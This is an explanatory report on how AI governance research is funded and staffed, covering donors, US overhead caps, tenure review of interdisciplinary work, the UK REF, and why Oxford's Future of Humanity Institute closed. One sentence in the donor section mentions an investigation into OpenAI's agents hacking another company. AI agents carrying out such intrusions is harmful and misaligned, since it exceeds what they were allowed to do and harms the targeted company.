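Schmidt Sciences funds technical safety. Its 2026 program covers how AI systems come to pursue the wrong goals, how to measure this and how to oversee systems more capable than people. A governance researcher could still qualify by studying whether a safety test predicts what a model will do in use, which regulators need to know. Schmidt prefers projects that bring several laboratories together, and it likes to pay one host university, which passes money to the others. Schmidt also managed a joint call for proposals on the risks of many AI agents interacting. The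 University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* lists Google DeepMind, Google.org and a British government research agency among the funders. The subjects include tools for governing such systems, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* rules out lobbying and efforts to influence legislation. A team could use this money to develop a monitoring tool but would need other funding to campaign for a law requiring it.

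Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, has run several funds. The largest, the Alignment Project, awarded more than £27 million to about 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each. The government promised a second round for summer 2026, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* now calls a similar program in 2026 "unlikely." A center that had planned to renew a postdoc with that money would have to find another source.

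The Institute's smaller grants are more relevant to governance. Its systemic safety program funds work to protect infrastructure and public services from the risks of AI, and received over 300 applications for 20 grants, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*. The research council EPSRC helped run the program, and the University of Cambridge's *AI Safety Institute* lists each grant as 12 months long. The UK government (2025) also advertised a Challenge Fund for research on developing AI safely and securely.

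Company gifts can be very small. Mace AI (2026) is paying for one doctoral student at the University of Virginia to study AI safety and interpretability during the 2026–27 academic year, with an option to renew. An American doctorate usually takes five years or more, so the university has to find money for the remaining years if the company doesn't renew.

| Funder and program | Size of grant | Length | Does it cover governance? |
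|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance | Usually $200,000–$2 million a year at first | One to two years | Yes |
| Astralis Foundation, middle powers | Mostly $100,000–$2 million | Not stated | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute, systemic safety | Up to £200,000 | One year | Partly |
| UK government, Challenge Fund | £50,000–£200,000 | Not stated | Partly |
| Cooperative AI Foundation and others, multi-agent safety | Up to $300,000, or up to $1 million | One to two years | Partly |
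| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI | Up to $1 million, or $1 million–$5 million | One to three years | No, technical safety |
| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | £50,000–£1 million | Not stated | No, technical safety |
| Mace AI, doctoral fellowship | One student | One year, renewable | No, technical safety |

The US National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic computer science, has also concentrated on the technical side. In 2023 its program on safe machine-learning systems awarded $10.9 million, partly with money from Open Philanthropy, so even public grants in this area have sometimes depended on the same donor.

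### Federal cuts and hiring freezes

In 2025 the Trump administration tried to cap overhead on federal research grants at 15%, starting with medical research, and the courts blocked it. Congress then barred any such cap during the 2026 fiscal year without its approval, according to *The 15% Cap That Almost Broke University Research*, an article by Granted AI, a company that helps people apply for grants. That fiscal year ended on September 30, 2026, so universities' protection now depends on later spending laws.

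The administration pointed out that universities accept much lower rates from private foundations. Coefficient and Schmidt pay at most 10%, which is less than the 15% cap. Universities can accept 10% from a foundation partly because federal grants pay more toward the same buildings and offices. If the federal rate fell to 15%, a university might start refusing foundation grants or ask donors for more. A cap could therefore affect an AI governance center that had never received a federal grant. In *Capped Costs, Increasing Pressures* (2025), the NEA, an American teachers' union, expects smaller universities to suffer more because they have less money from endowments and donors to fill the gap.

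The National Science Foundation canceled more than 1,000 existing grants in 2025. The White House proposed cutting the agency's 2026 budget by more than half, but Congress cut it by only a few percent. Stanford, MIT and Harvard all restricted hiring in early 2025. According to Granted AI's *The 15% Overhead Cap Is Dead*, universities that had been expanding their research paused recruitment even though the 15% cap on overhead never took effect.

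By 2026 all three universities were advertising research posts again, including the postdocs at FutureTech, RegLab and the Kempner Institute. Outside funders pay for many such posts, so a university saves little by blocking them. A freeze does more damage to permanent posts, which the university pays for itself. The uncertainty may therefore have pushed the field further toward fixed-term contracts, though nobody has published figures for AI governance to confirm this.

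### Do donors steer the research?

Donors influence which subjects researchers study. Coefficient's call excluded governance work without major relevance to global catastrophic risks. A researcher could get money to test whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, but probably not to test whether a city's hiring software discriminates, even though the two projects might use similar auditing methods. Coefficient says it expects many strong applicants to disagree significantly with its staff, but it also tells applicants that familiarity with its perspective will probably improve their chances.

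Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that the problem goes beyond any one funder's rules. Donors, researchers and company staff in AI safety often know one another socially, so a few ideas can dominate without anyone ordering it. For example, the article quotes Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who attributes the popularity of one kind of interpretability research to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. That is one critic's opinion, and many researchers think the work is valuable. The article discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, so at least one grantee has felt free to criticize the system that funds it.

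Money from AI companies raises a more direct conflict of interest. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total. It has promised that the gift will not influence which projects win funding, according to Particle News' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, and the AI Security Institute oversees the selection. This protects researchers much better than a direct gift to a laboratory would, because OpenAI can't easily punish one team for an unwelcome result, although it could still decline to contribute again.

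Philanthropy may not be a fully independent alternative, because much of the new money comes from the same AI companies. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says that wealth from Anthropic and OpenAI could add about $40 billion a year to American giving if both companies went public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the value of the companies being scrutinized. Berger denies that Coefficient is an "Anthropic Foundation" and says it has no personal stake in the companies' rivalry.

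Coefficient has been adding donors, which reduces its dependence on one family. In 2025 it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. But if many of the new donors hold AI shares, a fall in share prices could make them all poorer at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One commenter put the chance of this at 10% or higher, relying partly on an estimate from Claude. Anthropic has since gone public, so its employees can more easily sell shares and give the money away before any crash. Oxford's current grant is probably safe, but a crash could threaten its renewal in 2029.

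There is much less evidence that donors change what researchers find. Drug trials sponsored by companies report favorable results more often than other trials, but few AI governance projects test a sponsor's product so directly. Some Coefficient grantees have investigated or criticized AI companies. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked another company, and Osborne and Barez at Oxford have argued for better ways to restrain the companies that own AI. Coefficient wants that kind of scrutiny, though, so these cases don't show what would happen to a grantee who displeased it. A better test would be whether it renewed a center's grant after the center published strong evidence against the catastrophic risks Coefficient worries about.

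An endowment would free researchers from grant renewals, but it is expensive. If a university spends 4% of an endowment each year, it needs about £1.7 million to support one postdoc indefinitely. The whole Oxford grant would have paid for two such posts. Coefficient's leaders think that AI may transform the world within a few years and that money is worth more spent now than later, so they have little reason to choose two permanent posts over fourteen temporary ones.

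## How do departments and tenure committees judge work that crosses disciplines?

A center with a large grant can pay a researcher for years, but it can't award tenure by itself. Professors in a department have to decide that the research is good by the standards of their discipline, and a researcher who works across two disciplines may have done half of it by the standards of the other.

In a survey for a 2004 report, provosts, who run universities' academic affairs, ranked promotion first among five major obstacles to interdisciplinary research on their campuses (Klein, 2017). A 2015 report on team science found that most universities still had no comprehensive and explicit criteria for judging such work.

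### A tenure case, step by step

Details vary, but most American research universities follow a similar sequence.

1. **Annual review.** The department chair discusses research, teaching and service with the assistant professor every year. A more thorough review, often in the third year, decides whether to renew the contract.
2. **Dossier.** In about the sixth year the candidate submits a CV, selected publications, and statements on research and teaching. The dossier also lists service, which means committee work and help to people outside the university.
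3. **Outside letters.** The department asks senior professors elsewhere, often eight or more, to assess the research. They usually have to compare the candidate with others at the same career stage, and sometimes say whether their own university would grant tenure.
4. **Department vote.** A small committee writes a report, then the tenured professors discuss the case and vote.
5. **School committee.** Professors from several departments review the case and advise the dean.
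6. **University review.** A university-wide committee advises the provost or president, and the trustees normally approve the result.

People at each stage of a tenure review tend to know less about the candidate's subject than those at the stage before. A chemist on the university committee can't tell whether a proof about training runs is original, so she relies on the letters and the department's vote. If the department votes 18 to 2 and the letters are enthusiastic, the case will probably succeed. It may fail if the vote is 12 to 8, even though that is a majority.

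Candidates should learn early, through annual reviews, if their work won't count toward tenure. But a chair's advice usually doesn't bind the committee, and the department may have a new chair by the time of the vote. An assistant professor's first chair might encourage her to advise a regulator, only for a later chair to consider it a distraction.

### Where hybrid work loses credit

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences. The leading machine-learning conferences use peer review and reject roughly three-quarters of submissions. Papers are short and often have five or more authors. The first author usually did most of the work, and the last usually led the laboratory. Law professors often write alone, and their articles can exceed 20,000 words. They publish in law reviews, where mostly students choose the articles. Political scientists value books and peer-reviewed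 journals, which can take more than a year to publish an article. These differences may lead a law professor to find a conference paper slight, or a computer scientist to question a law article because no one with a doctorate reviewed it.

Coauthored work is particularly hard to judge. In a *Scaling Laws* podcast about how universities discourage useful work on AI policy (Frazier, Hurwitz and Chilson, 2025), Kevin Frazier recalls asking the chair of a law school's tenure committee whether he would get credit for papers written with computer scientists, economists or political scientists. The chair asked how he could know that Frazier hadn't written 1% of the paper and his coauthor 99%. This is one person's story, and other law schools may be more welcoming. But the chair had a practical difficulty, because a discipline where people mostly write alone has little practice in dividing credit.

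Policy reports often count as service, which rarely wins anyone tenure at a research university. A report that leads a government to rewrite a rule may therefore help its author less than a conference paper that a few dozen people cite. Policy schools tend to give reports more credit, though they usually want peer-reviewed research as well.

Suppose an assistant professor has spent six years studying how to check what data centers are computing. She has published 12 conference papers, two law review articles and one article in a political science journal. She has also written three policy reports and built a monitoring tool. The table shows how three committees might judge this hypothetical record.

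| Work | Computer science department | Law school | Policy school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 papers at machine-learning and security conferences | Full credit, especially where she was first or last author | Evidence of technical expertise, but not legal scholarship | Credit, if referees explain why the papers matter |
| Two law review articles, one written with an engineer | A welcome sign of breadth | Full credit for one, questions about her share of the other | Some credit, with doubts about student editors |
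| One article in a political science journal | Little credit | Some credit | Full credit |
| Three policy reports, one of which a regulator used to draft a rule | Service | Mostly service | Service or some research credit, helped by the regulator's use of one |
| A monitoring tool that two governments have tested | Credit, if a good paper describes it | Little credit | Evidence of influence |

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a successful candidate typically has 24 conference papers in computer science, five articles in law, or eight journal articles in political science. She has half of a computer scientist's record, 40% of a lawyer's and an eighth of a political scientist's. These fractions add up to slightly more than one, so by this measure she has done as much as a successful specialist in any of the three fields, even without counting the reports and the tool. But no committee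 adds them up, and each compares her with specialists who spent all six years on its subject.

Good committees look beyond the number of papers, since a paper that opens up a new line of research can be worth more than ten routine ones. Her best chance is probably in computer science, if two or three of her conference papers have been influential. She would then get tenure mainly for her technical work, and the department would treat her other work as a bonus.

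Outside letters can make things worse for a tenure candidate who works in both machine learning and law. A machine-learning professor may praise her experiments but add that he isn't qualified to assess her law articles, and a law professor may write the reverse. A committee used to unqualified praise could mistake these honest caveats for lukewarm support. Referees also struggle to compare her with people at the same stage, because few have a similar mix of work.

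Referees are also hard to find in technical AI governance. Universities usually prefer letters from tenured professors, but many of the field's experts are doctoral students or work at companies, nonprofits and government institutes. Universities also tend to exclude or discount letters from recent coauthors. The paper by Reuel and colleagues that defines the field has 33 authors, and the Oxford report on risk management by Ziosi and colleagues has 29. A candidate who helped write both could lose dozens of her best-qualified referees.

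### What happens to interdisciplinary careers?

Nobody appears to have followed technical AI governance researchers through tenure review. The evidence comes from other sciences, and most of it concerns papers and grants, not tenure votes.

Interdisciplinary scientists seem to publish slightly less. Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, studied 854 scientists at 52 American university research centers that worked with industry, along with about 32,000 of their articles. They scored an article as more interdisciplinary if its references covered several fields, and higher still if those fields were far apart, such as chemical engineering and anthropology.

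They then compared a scientist at the 80th percentile of this measure with one at the 20th, after allowing for differences such as career length. The more interdisciplinary scientist had fewer articles (24 rather than 26) but more citations (297 rather than 253). The citation comparison assumes that both scientists published the same number of articles. When Leahey and colleagues also counted the citations lost through publishing less, the overall effect was slightly negative. These figures come from a draft of the study, which *Administrative Science Quarterly* later published.

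Losing two articles over a career is a small loss. Uneven results may be a greater danger to someone awaiting tenure, because the interdisciplinary scientists had more highly cited papers but also more that hardly anyone cited. A committee that decides after six years might see only two failures because the first success comes in year eight.

Most of the delay in publishing interdisciplinary work seems to arise before a paper reaches a journal. Leahey (2017), in *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity*, concludes that the largest hurdle is planning, coordinating and conducting the research. The study found no sign that more interdisciplinary papers spent longer in review, though this check covered only 711 articles in two journals. Scientists who kept working with the same collaborators lost less productivity, presumably because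 they had learned to understand one another, but belonging to a center made no clear difference.

The loss also depended on combining distant fields in the same paper. Scientists who wrote separate papers for different disciplines published more than others, so the assistant professor could send her measurements to a machine-learning conference and her legal argument to a law review. But her most useful contribution may be to show how the two connect, for example how much measurement error a treaty limit can tolerate. Publishing the two parts separately would leave that out, or move it to a policy report that counts as service.

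The study is a reasonable guide to this field in that its scientists worked at centers, but it is weaker in other respects. Its articles date from 2005 or earlier, and AI systems that can explain an unfamiliar literature to a newcomer may since have made it easier to work in two fields. But computer science and law are far apart. Leahey and colleagues found little or no productivity loss in fields where interdisciplinary work was common, so researchers may do better as technical AI governance becomes more established.

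Interdisciplinary papers can fare better or worse in peer review, depending on whether their references or their topics are broad. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) analyzed 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 science and technology journals. A one-standard-deviation increase in the breadth of a paper's references was associated with a 0.9 percentage point higher chance of acceptance, while the same increase in the breadth of its topic, measured from the title and abstract, was associated with a 1.2 point lower chance.

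Hindi (2025), in *Study*, quotes Teplitskiy's explanation that a paper on a broad topic has to please several audiences, while broad references may show that the writer has drawn on more information. The penalty for a broad topic shrank if the references were also broad or the journal described itself as interdisciplinary. All the journals belonged to a physics publisher, so the results are weak evidence about law reviews or machine-learning conferences, but the pattern is plausible for technical AI governance. An engineering paper on power meters could cite arms-control history without much risk, as long as its abstract read like engineering. However, a diplomat searching for work on treaties might never find it.

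The penalty for interdisciplinary work is larger in grant applications. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, examined all 18,476 proposals to Australia's main national program for fundamental research from 2010 to 2014. Applicants had to choose from 1,238 research codes and state what percentage of the project each represented. The researchers scored each proposal's mix of codes with a biodiversity formula from ecology that counts distantly related species as more diverse than close relatives. A collaboration between biologists and artists therefore scored higher than one between biochemists and geneticists.

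The researchers' fitted equation gave a single-field proposal about a 20.5% chance of funding and a proposal with the maximum interdisciplinarity score about a 14.7% chance. Most real proposals fell between these extremes. The gap appeared in nearly all fields and remained after the researchers allowed for the applicants' institutions. The study doesn't show whether reviewers misunderstood the interdisciplinary proposals or whether some of those proposals were less focused.

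That result applies best to general government competitions. A funder that specifically asks for technical AI governance, as Coefficient Giving did, has already decided that the combination is worthwhile. But a computer science department may be more impressed by a national research grant than by a donor's, and the hybrid researcher would be competing with specialists for the national grant.

British data look more encouraging for people who already have permanent posts. In *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better long-term funding performance*, Sun, Livan and colleagues (2021) studied 44,419 grants that seven British research councils awarded from 2006 to 2018. Each council covers a group of disciplines, so the researchers counted investigators as interdisciplinary if two or more councils had funded their work. They matched 709 interdisciplinary investigators with 709 who had similar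 records in 2006–2010 but funding from only one council, then compared the two groups' outcomes in 2011–2018.

The interdisciplinary investigators won 0.23 more grants each, or roughly one extra for every four people. Their grants also ranked about three percentile points higher in value. In an earlier comparison of 958 pairs, however, they had received fewer citations. Sun and colleagues had no data on failed applications, so the interdisciplinary investigators may have applied more often. Someone can win more grants in total while losing a larger share of competitions, so this finding is compatible with the Australian result.

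British research councils also generally require a principal investigator to have a permanent post, so the study leaves out people who gave up on getting one or never got one. A postdoc in Oxford whose contract ends in two years can take little reassurance from its findings.

*Slow convergence* (Berkes, Marion and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to counting the researchers who left. Berkes and colleagues followed 154,021 people who earned biomedical doctorates between 1970 and 2013, and measured the share of references in their earliest papers that came from outside their main discipline. They treated a career as over when someone had published nothing for five years. Half of the most interdisciplinary 1% had stopped publishing by year eight, while it took more than 20 years for half of the moderately interdisciplinary researchers to stop. Berkes and colleagues note that someone who has done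 a postdoc might face a tenure review around year eight.

The least interdisciplinary quarter of researchers also stopped earlier than those in the middle, so some breadth seems safer than none. Researchers who started broad tended to become narrower, especially in the first few years after the doctorate, and those who started narrow became broader. This fits the familiar advice to establish yourself in one discipline, get tenure, and then branch out. Following that advice would delay interdisciplinary work on AI governance, where governments want answers in the next few years.

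The eight-year figure is not a reliable forecast for hybrid researchers. The top 1% is an extreme group, and biomedical careers depend on laboratories and medical grants. The study also relied on PubMed, a database of mainly biomedical papers, so a biologist who moved into computer science and published only at its conferences might seem to have stopped publishing. Someone who joined a regulator might seem to have stopped too, although in AI governance that move can be a success.

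The five studies are more consistent than they first appear. Interdisciplinary work takes time and costs money early in a career, and some of its rewards come only after the tenure decision. The penalties in papers and peer review are too small to explain the early exits by themselves, but they could still decide a close tenure case.

### The case for disciplinary standards

A university has good reasons to be strict about tenure, because a mistake is expensive and can rarely be reversed. At the salaries San Diego estimated for its professor of AI and public policy, thirty years of pay would total between $4.4 million and $8 million before benefits or raises. A committee therefore needs someone who can tell whether the candidate's proofs are correct, and usually only specialists can.

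Without such checks, a researcher could impress lawyers with mathematics that a computer scientist would find trivial, or impress computer scientists with a legal argument that courts rejected decades ago. Misjudging this work could have serious consequences because the field advises governments. For example, an inspector who relies on a flawed monitoring method may declare an illegal training run lawful.

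Influence on policy is also poor evidence that research is correct. A researcher could have persuaded policymakers to promote watermarking before anyone knew how well it worked, and been wrong. Ministers may listen to someone because the research is good, or because it is convenient or comes from a famous university. Peer reviewers make errors too, but they at least assess whether the work is right.

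Disciplines also protect researchers. If interest in compute treaties disappears, a tenured computer science professor can move to another subject and still teach courses in the department. A post defined by one policy problem could lose its purpose when the problem changes.

But strict standards don't always work as quality control. Fini writes in the undated article *Our study shows multidisciplinarity is a risky career move* that colleagues penalize interdisciplinary scientists more heavily the better they perform, because those scientists seem to threaten the status quo. If committees were only screening out weak work, the best performers should suffer least. Leahey and colleagues also found no evidence that interdisciplinary papers were of lower quality. In a small sample of working papers, those later published were, if anything, more interdisciplinary than those that were not.

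A department can consider more of a candidate's work without lowering its standards. It could ask computer scientists to assess the experiments and lawyers to assess the legal argument, telling both groups that they aren't expected to judge everything. It could then ask a few people who know both fields whether the combination achieves something new. It could also send an important policy report to outside experts, as it would a book. This would take more work than counting papers, but the department would be evaluating the reports rather than ignoring them or accepting them just because a minister accepted them.

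### Joint appointments

A joint appointment gives one person a post in two departments or schools. The two units usually sign an agreement on how to divide the person's salary, teaching and committee work, and how to handle the tenure case. Often one unit is the "tenure home," whose professors vote on the case, while the other only gives an opinion. In other cases, both must approve tenure.

If only one department votes on tenure, the candidate may spend years teaching and advising students for the other, and that work has little effect on the decision. If both vote, the candidate has to meet two sets of standards. If each department would approve 80% of such candidates, the share approved by both would be between 60%, if they never rejected the same person, and 80%, if they always agreed.

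The duties of a joint appointment also tend to exceed one full job. A professor with half a post in each of two departments still has to sit through full faculty meetings in both, and each department may not notice how much the other is asking for. If each expects 60% of a normal workload, the professor has a 120% job during the years when research matters most. Leahey and colleagues cite a study that found Stanford professors became less productive after taking joint appointments. Extra meetings or the time it takes to learn a new subject could explain the drop.

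Distance between buildings makes it harder to work across disciplines. Frazier says he heard people at Harvard Law School refuse invitations to the Kennedy School because it was a 13-minute walk. Gus Hurwitz, a law scholar at the University of Pennsylvania who mostly teaches engineering students, describes a more serious obstacle. He wouldn't want a tenure-track post in engineering because the department would expect him to win engineering grants, supervise engineering doctorates and sit on engineering committees, and wouldn't know how to evaluate the work he does instead.

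Peter Henderson has a joint appointment at Princeton, so he has to convince both computer scientists and policy scholars that his work is good. His doctorate in computer science and his law degree should make that easier. But Princeton has no law school, so law professors elsewhere will probably have to vouch for his legal writing if it is to count for much.

Daniel Ho has a simpler arrangement at Stanford, with only a courtesy appointment in computer science. Such appointments normally carry few duties and give the host department no vote on the person's tenure. Stanford's computer scientists can therefore collaborate with Ho without deciding whether his work is good computer science. The arrangement suits someone already secure in their main field, but it would do little for a junior researcher who needed the computer scientists' support to get tenure.

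Stephen Casper's tenure-track post at Harvard's Kennedy School has one set of main duties, and one group of colleagues will presumably vote first on his tenure. They will rely heavily on outside letters to judge his technical papers. The school has at least accepted in principle that combining technical and policy work belongs there, since it hired him to do both.

UC San Diego may have ruled out a joint appointment for its AI and policy post to avoid some of these problems. Universities have also tried group hiring and co-hires, in which a central institute pays part of a professor's salary, but a department usually still controls the tenure case.

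### How British research assessment rewards policy work

In Britain, a policy report can earn a university money if it is based on good research. The Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment of university research, helps determine how universities share roughly £2 billion a year. The government's funding bodies last completed it in 2021 and will next complete it in 2029. Panels of experts grade each subject on three elements. In December 2025, the funding bodies revised how much each element will count in 2029.

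| Element | Weight in 2021 | Weight in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to knowledge, mainly through publications | 60% | 55% |
| Impact outside universities | 25% | 25% |
| Research environment, including strategy and support for staff | 15% | 20% |

To earn credit for impact, a university submits case studies showing that its research changed something outside academia, such as a law, a public service or a company's practice. It must provide evidence, such as a government document that cites the research or a letter from an official. Downloads and meetings with ministers don't count unless they led to some change. In 2021 the research also had to meet an international standard of quality, so a professor's advice alone couldn't earn credit.

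Under the 2021 rules, a case study from a unit with the equivalent of 15 full-time researchers counted about eight times as much as a publication. Such a unit submitted about 38 publications, each determining about 1.6% of its overall result, and two case studies, each determining 12.5%. If the invented assistant professor worked there, the report that a regulator used to draft a rule could become one of the unit's most valuable pieces of work, provided her research supported the report.

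Cambridge might make a similar case for the three members of its Future of Intelligence center who advise the EU. The university could submit a case study if it showed that the center's research on evaluation had changed how regulators test models, but sitting on a panel wouldn't count as impact in itself.

The UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF) still sorts research by discipline, with separate panels for computer science, engineering, law and politics. In 2021 each panel had members responsible for interdisciplinary work, and panels could ask one another for advice. But a university has to choose which panel to send a project on data-center verification to, and may have to decide whether computer scientists or political scientists are more likely to value it.

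Departments, not the REF, set the rules for appointments, probation and promotion, and many still care most about publications and grants. A center can also clash with its host faculty over standards, as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute did. The REF gives heads of department a financial reason to value policy work, which their American counterparts usually lack, but it doesn't require departments to turn a two-year contract into a permanent post.

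Credit for impact belongs to the university where the research took place, and that university can submit the case study after the researcher has left. This may weaken a researcher's bargaining position, because a rival university that hires them for their influence on the EU's AI Act would get credit only for what they do next.

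## Why did Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute close?

The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford center that studied the greatest risks and opportunities facing humanity, closed on April 16, 2024, after 19 years. It had helped found the study of AI governance and attracted more money than it managed to spend. But it belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Its former staff still disagree about whether the faculty or the institute's own management did more to cause the closure.

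### From three researchers to forty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million that year. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the institute's share could pay a few people for three years. The institute became part of the Faculty of Philosophy, where Bostrom already worked.

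This arrangement made sense while the institute was small. In the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls that it began with only three paid researchers besides the director. They felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognize, and produced 40 journal papers in less than two years. Some of this work had little to do with their main interests but helped pay the bills.

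Interest in AI made the institute much bigger. Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, about machines far more capable than people, attracted donors. Open Philanthropy gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, the second then the largest gift in the faculty's history. Just before the pandemic the institute had about 40 staff, including AI safety researchers, a biosecurity team and an AI governance group. According to Ough, it had outgrown its host faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

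Some of the institute's research would now count as technical AI governance. In 2020, for example, its researchers helped develop the idea of "structured transparency," which means using technology to control exactly what each party can learn from shared information. An inspector might use such technology to check one fact about a company's data without seeing the rest.

### Rules for a different kind of work

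Niel Bowerman, the institute's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world." The institute's researchers didn't have to teach, and they felt less need to publish in journals as unrestricted donations grew, which gave them time to start new subjects. But a philosophy faculty mainly expects its members to teach and publish journal articles, so the philosophers had few reasons of their own to want the institute there.

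The faculty and the institute also hired differently. Bostrom complained that when a teacher of ancient philosophy retired, perhaps after 40 years, the faculty was used to hiring another one. The institute wanted to recruit quickly for subjects that had barely existed a few years earlier. Sandberg found it "nearly impossible" to arrange senior posts for people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. He says the rules also shut out candidates without a conventional academic background, so an experienced engineer from a regulator would have faced both obstacles.

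Most researchers had contracts of two or three years, and perhaps 30% were offered extensions. Sandberg defends the short contracts, arguing that they let the institute take a chance on unusual people even though Oxford makes it almost impossible to fire anyone. The philosopher Richard Chappell objected that such contracts put off mid-career academics, especially those with families, who would have to give up tenure to accept one. He was commenting on *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Pablo, 2024), a forum post about the report of the same title.

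Short contracts also create a lot of paperwork. Suppose a center has 40 people whose contracts last two and a half years on average. About 16 contracts end each year, and if the center extends 30% of them, it must recruit about 11 people a year to stay the same size. A philosophy faculty that mostly hires permanent teachers may have no staff to handle these extensions and hires.

Grants were slow too. Carrick Flynn, who worked in the institute's administration, needed 308 emails to get one small grant into its account, after both the funder and the university had approved it. One of the institute's administrators jokingly named that amount of work "the Oxford." At five minutes an email, it comes to more than three working days.

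The institute sometimes couldn't take money that funders offered. Early in the pandemic, Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project there that advised officials from several governments and had 10,000 users a day. He wanted to produce longer-range forecasts for the whole world that could warn of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered to pay, but Oxford found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the team would have used it to hire outside software engineers, and the project never expanded. Kulveit has said the funder was inflexible too, because it couldn't pay a charity instead without a long vetting process. A center that builds monitoring tools for regulators could easily run into the same problem, because it may need programmers for a few months at short notice.

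The faculty probably gained little from the institute's large grants. Under Open Philanthropy's usual 10% limit on overhead, a £13.3 million grant would include about £1.2 million for it. If Oxford divided this as Cambridge does, the faculty would have received about £240,000, enough to employ one administrator for roughly five years. These are estimates, since neither side has published the real figures, but they suggest why a department might see a record donation mainly as extra work.

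### The freeze

The hiring freeze began in late 2020. The faculty allowed occasional exceptions, but a center that depends on short contracts shrinks quickly when it can't replace people who leave. By June 2022 the institute had no more staff than in 2017, partly because its AI governance group had left. Much of the £13.3 million grant remained unspent. At 2025 costs, the full grant could have paid 40 postdocs for more than four years.

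The institute asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the university reacted badly. Threatening to withhold the next grant gives a donor little leverage over a faculty that has already forbidden the center to raise money.

Two scandals then damaged the institute's reputation. In late 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's fraudulent cryptocurrency business collapsed. He had been planning large donations to causes like the institute's. In January 2023 Bostrom published a racist email he had written in 1996, along with an apology, after learning that a critic was about to release it. Oxford suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere.

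During the suspension, Bostrom could not contact his colleagues or work for the institute. His staff wanted to know whether it had a future, but the university reportedly refused to discuss this with them because it was a matter for the director. As a result, nobody could negotiate for the institute for about seven months.

Over these years the institute's senior staff considered several ways to save it. Bostrom could have continued to lead the research while a chief executive took over management, or the institute could have joined one of Oxford's colleges, moved to the physics department, or left the university. None of these plans succeeded. Many staff wanted to keep their connection with Oxford, and some suspected the philosophers of blocking the move to physics, though they offered no public proof. In March 2024 a university IT worker told the AI researcher Lewis Hammond that the institute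 was closing and that he would have to return his computer.

### The faculty's fault or the institute's?

Oxford has said very little about why it closed the institute. It told Ough that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided on the closure after doing so. *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, an article in the student newspaper Cherwell, quotes a spokesperson who called the decision "difficult" but gave no reason for it. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that his email had played no part in the decision.

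Many former staff blame the faculty. A closing statement by the institute refers to "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty, and Flynn wrote that "Oxford killed it." All the former staff Ough interviewed believed the freezes were part of a deliberate effort to stifle their work. Several said relations worsened after Chris Timpson became the faculty's chair in 2018. Timpson declined to comment.

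Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at the institute for four years and helped start Cambridge's existential-risk center during that time, puts more of the blame on Bostrom. In a comment on Pablo's post, Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that the biggest cause of the closure was probably that the relationship with the faculty was managed poorly. The institute also praised administrators for working extreme hours when it should have fixed the problems that made those hours necessary. One of them, Tanya Singh, sometimes worked 22 hours in a day. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the institute could have repaired the situation early on, before both sides became too frustrated.

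Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the institute's program for young researchers, made a similar criticism when he resigned in August 2021. His letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with staff and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Someone passed the letter to the faculty against Cotton-Barratt's wishes. Bostrom thought the letter was well-meant but had set the institute back by about a year.

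Most of the institute's known offenses were minor. Staff used Gmail when the university wanted them to use Outlook, and traveled without completing risk assessments. The institute once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. Small lapses like these can make administrators much less willing to help a center that regularly needs them to make exceptions. Sandberg, who is otherwise critical of the faculty, admits that the institute put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages. It also kept an informal structure for too long as it grew.

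The freeze started before Cotton-Barratt's letter, Bankman-Fried's collapse and the publication of Bostrom's email, so none of these caused the original breakdown, though each may have made a rescue harder. The most likely explanation is that the faculty's procedures were a poor fit for a large, fast-moving center, and that the institute had too few friends in the faculty to get them changed. It's hard to say more, because nearly all the detailed evidence comes from people who lost their jobs or left in frustration. Oxford may have had reasons it could not publish, such as personnel matters.

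### Why the Centre for the Governance of AI left

The institute's largest team left Oxford in 2021, before the closure, to become an independent nonprofit. Allan Dafoe, an expert on the international politics of AI, had started it in 2017 as a program on AI governance, and it became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) the following year.

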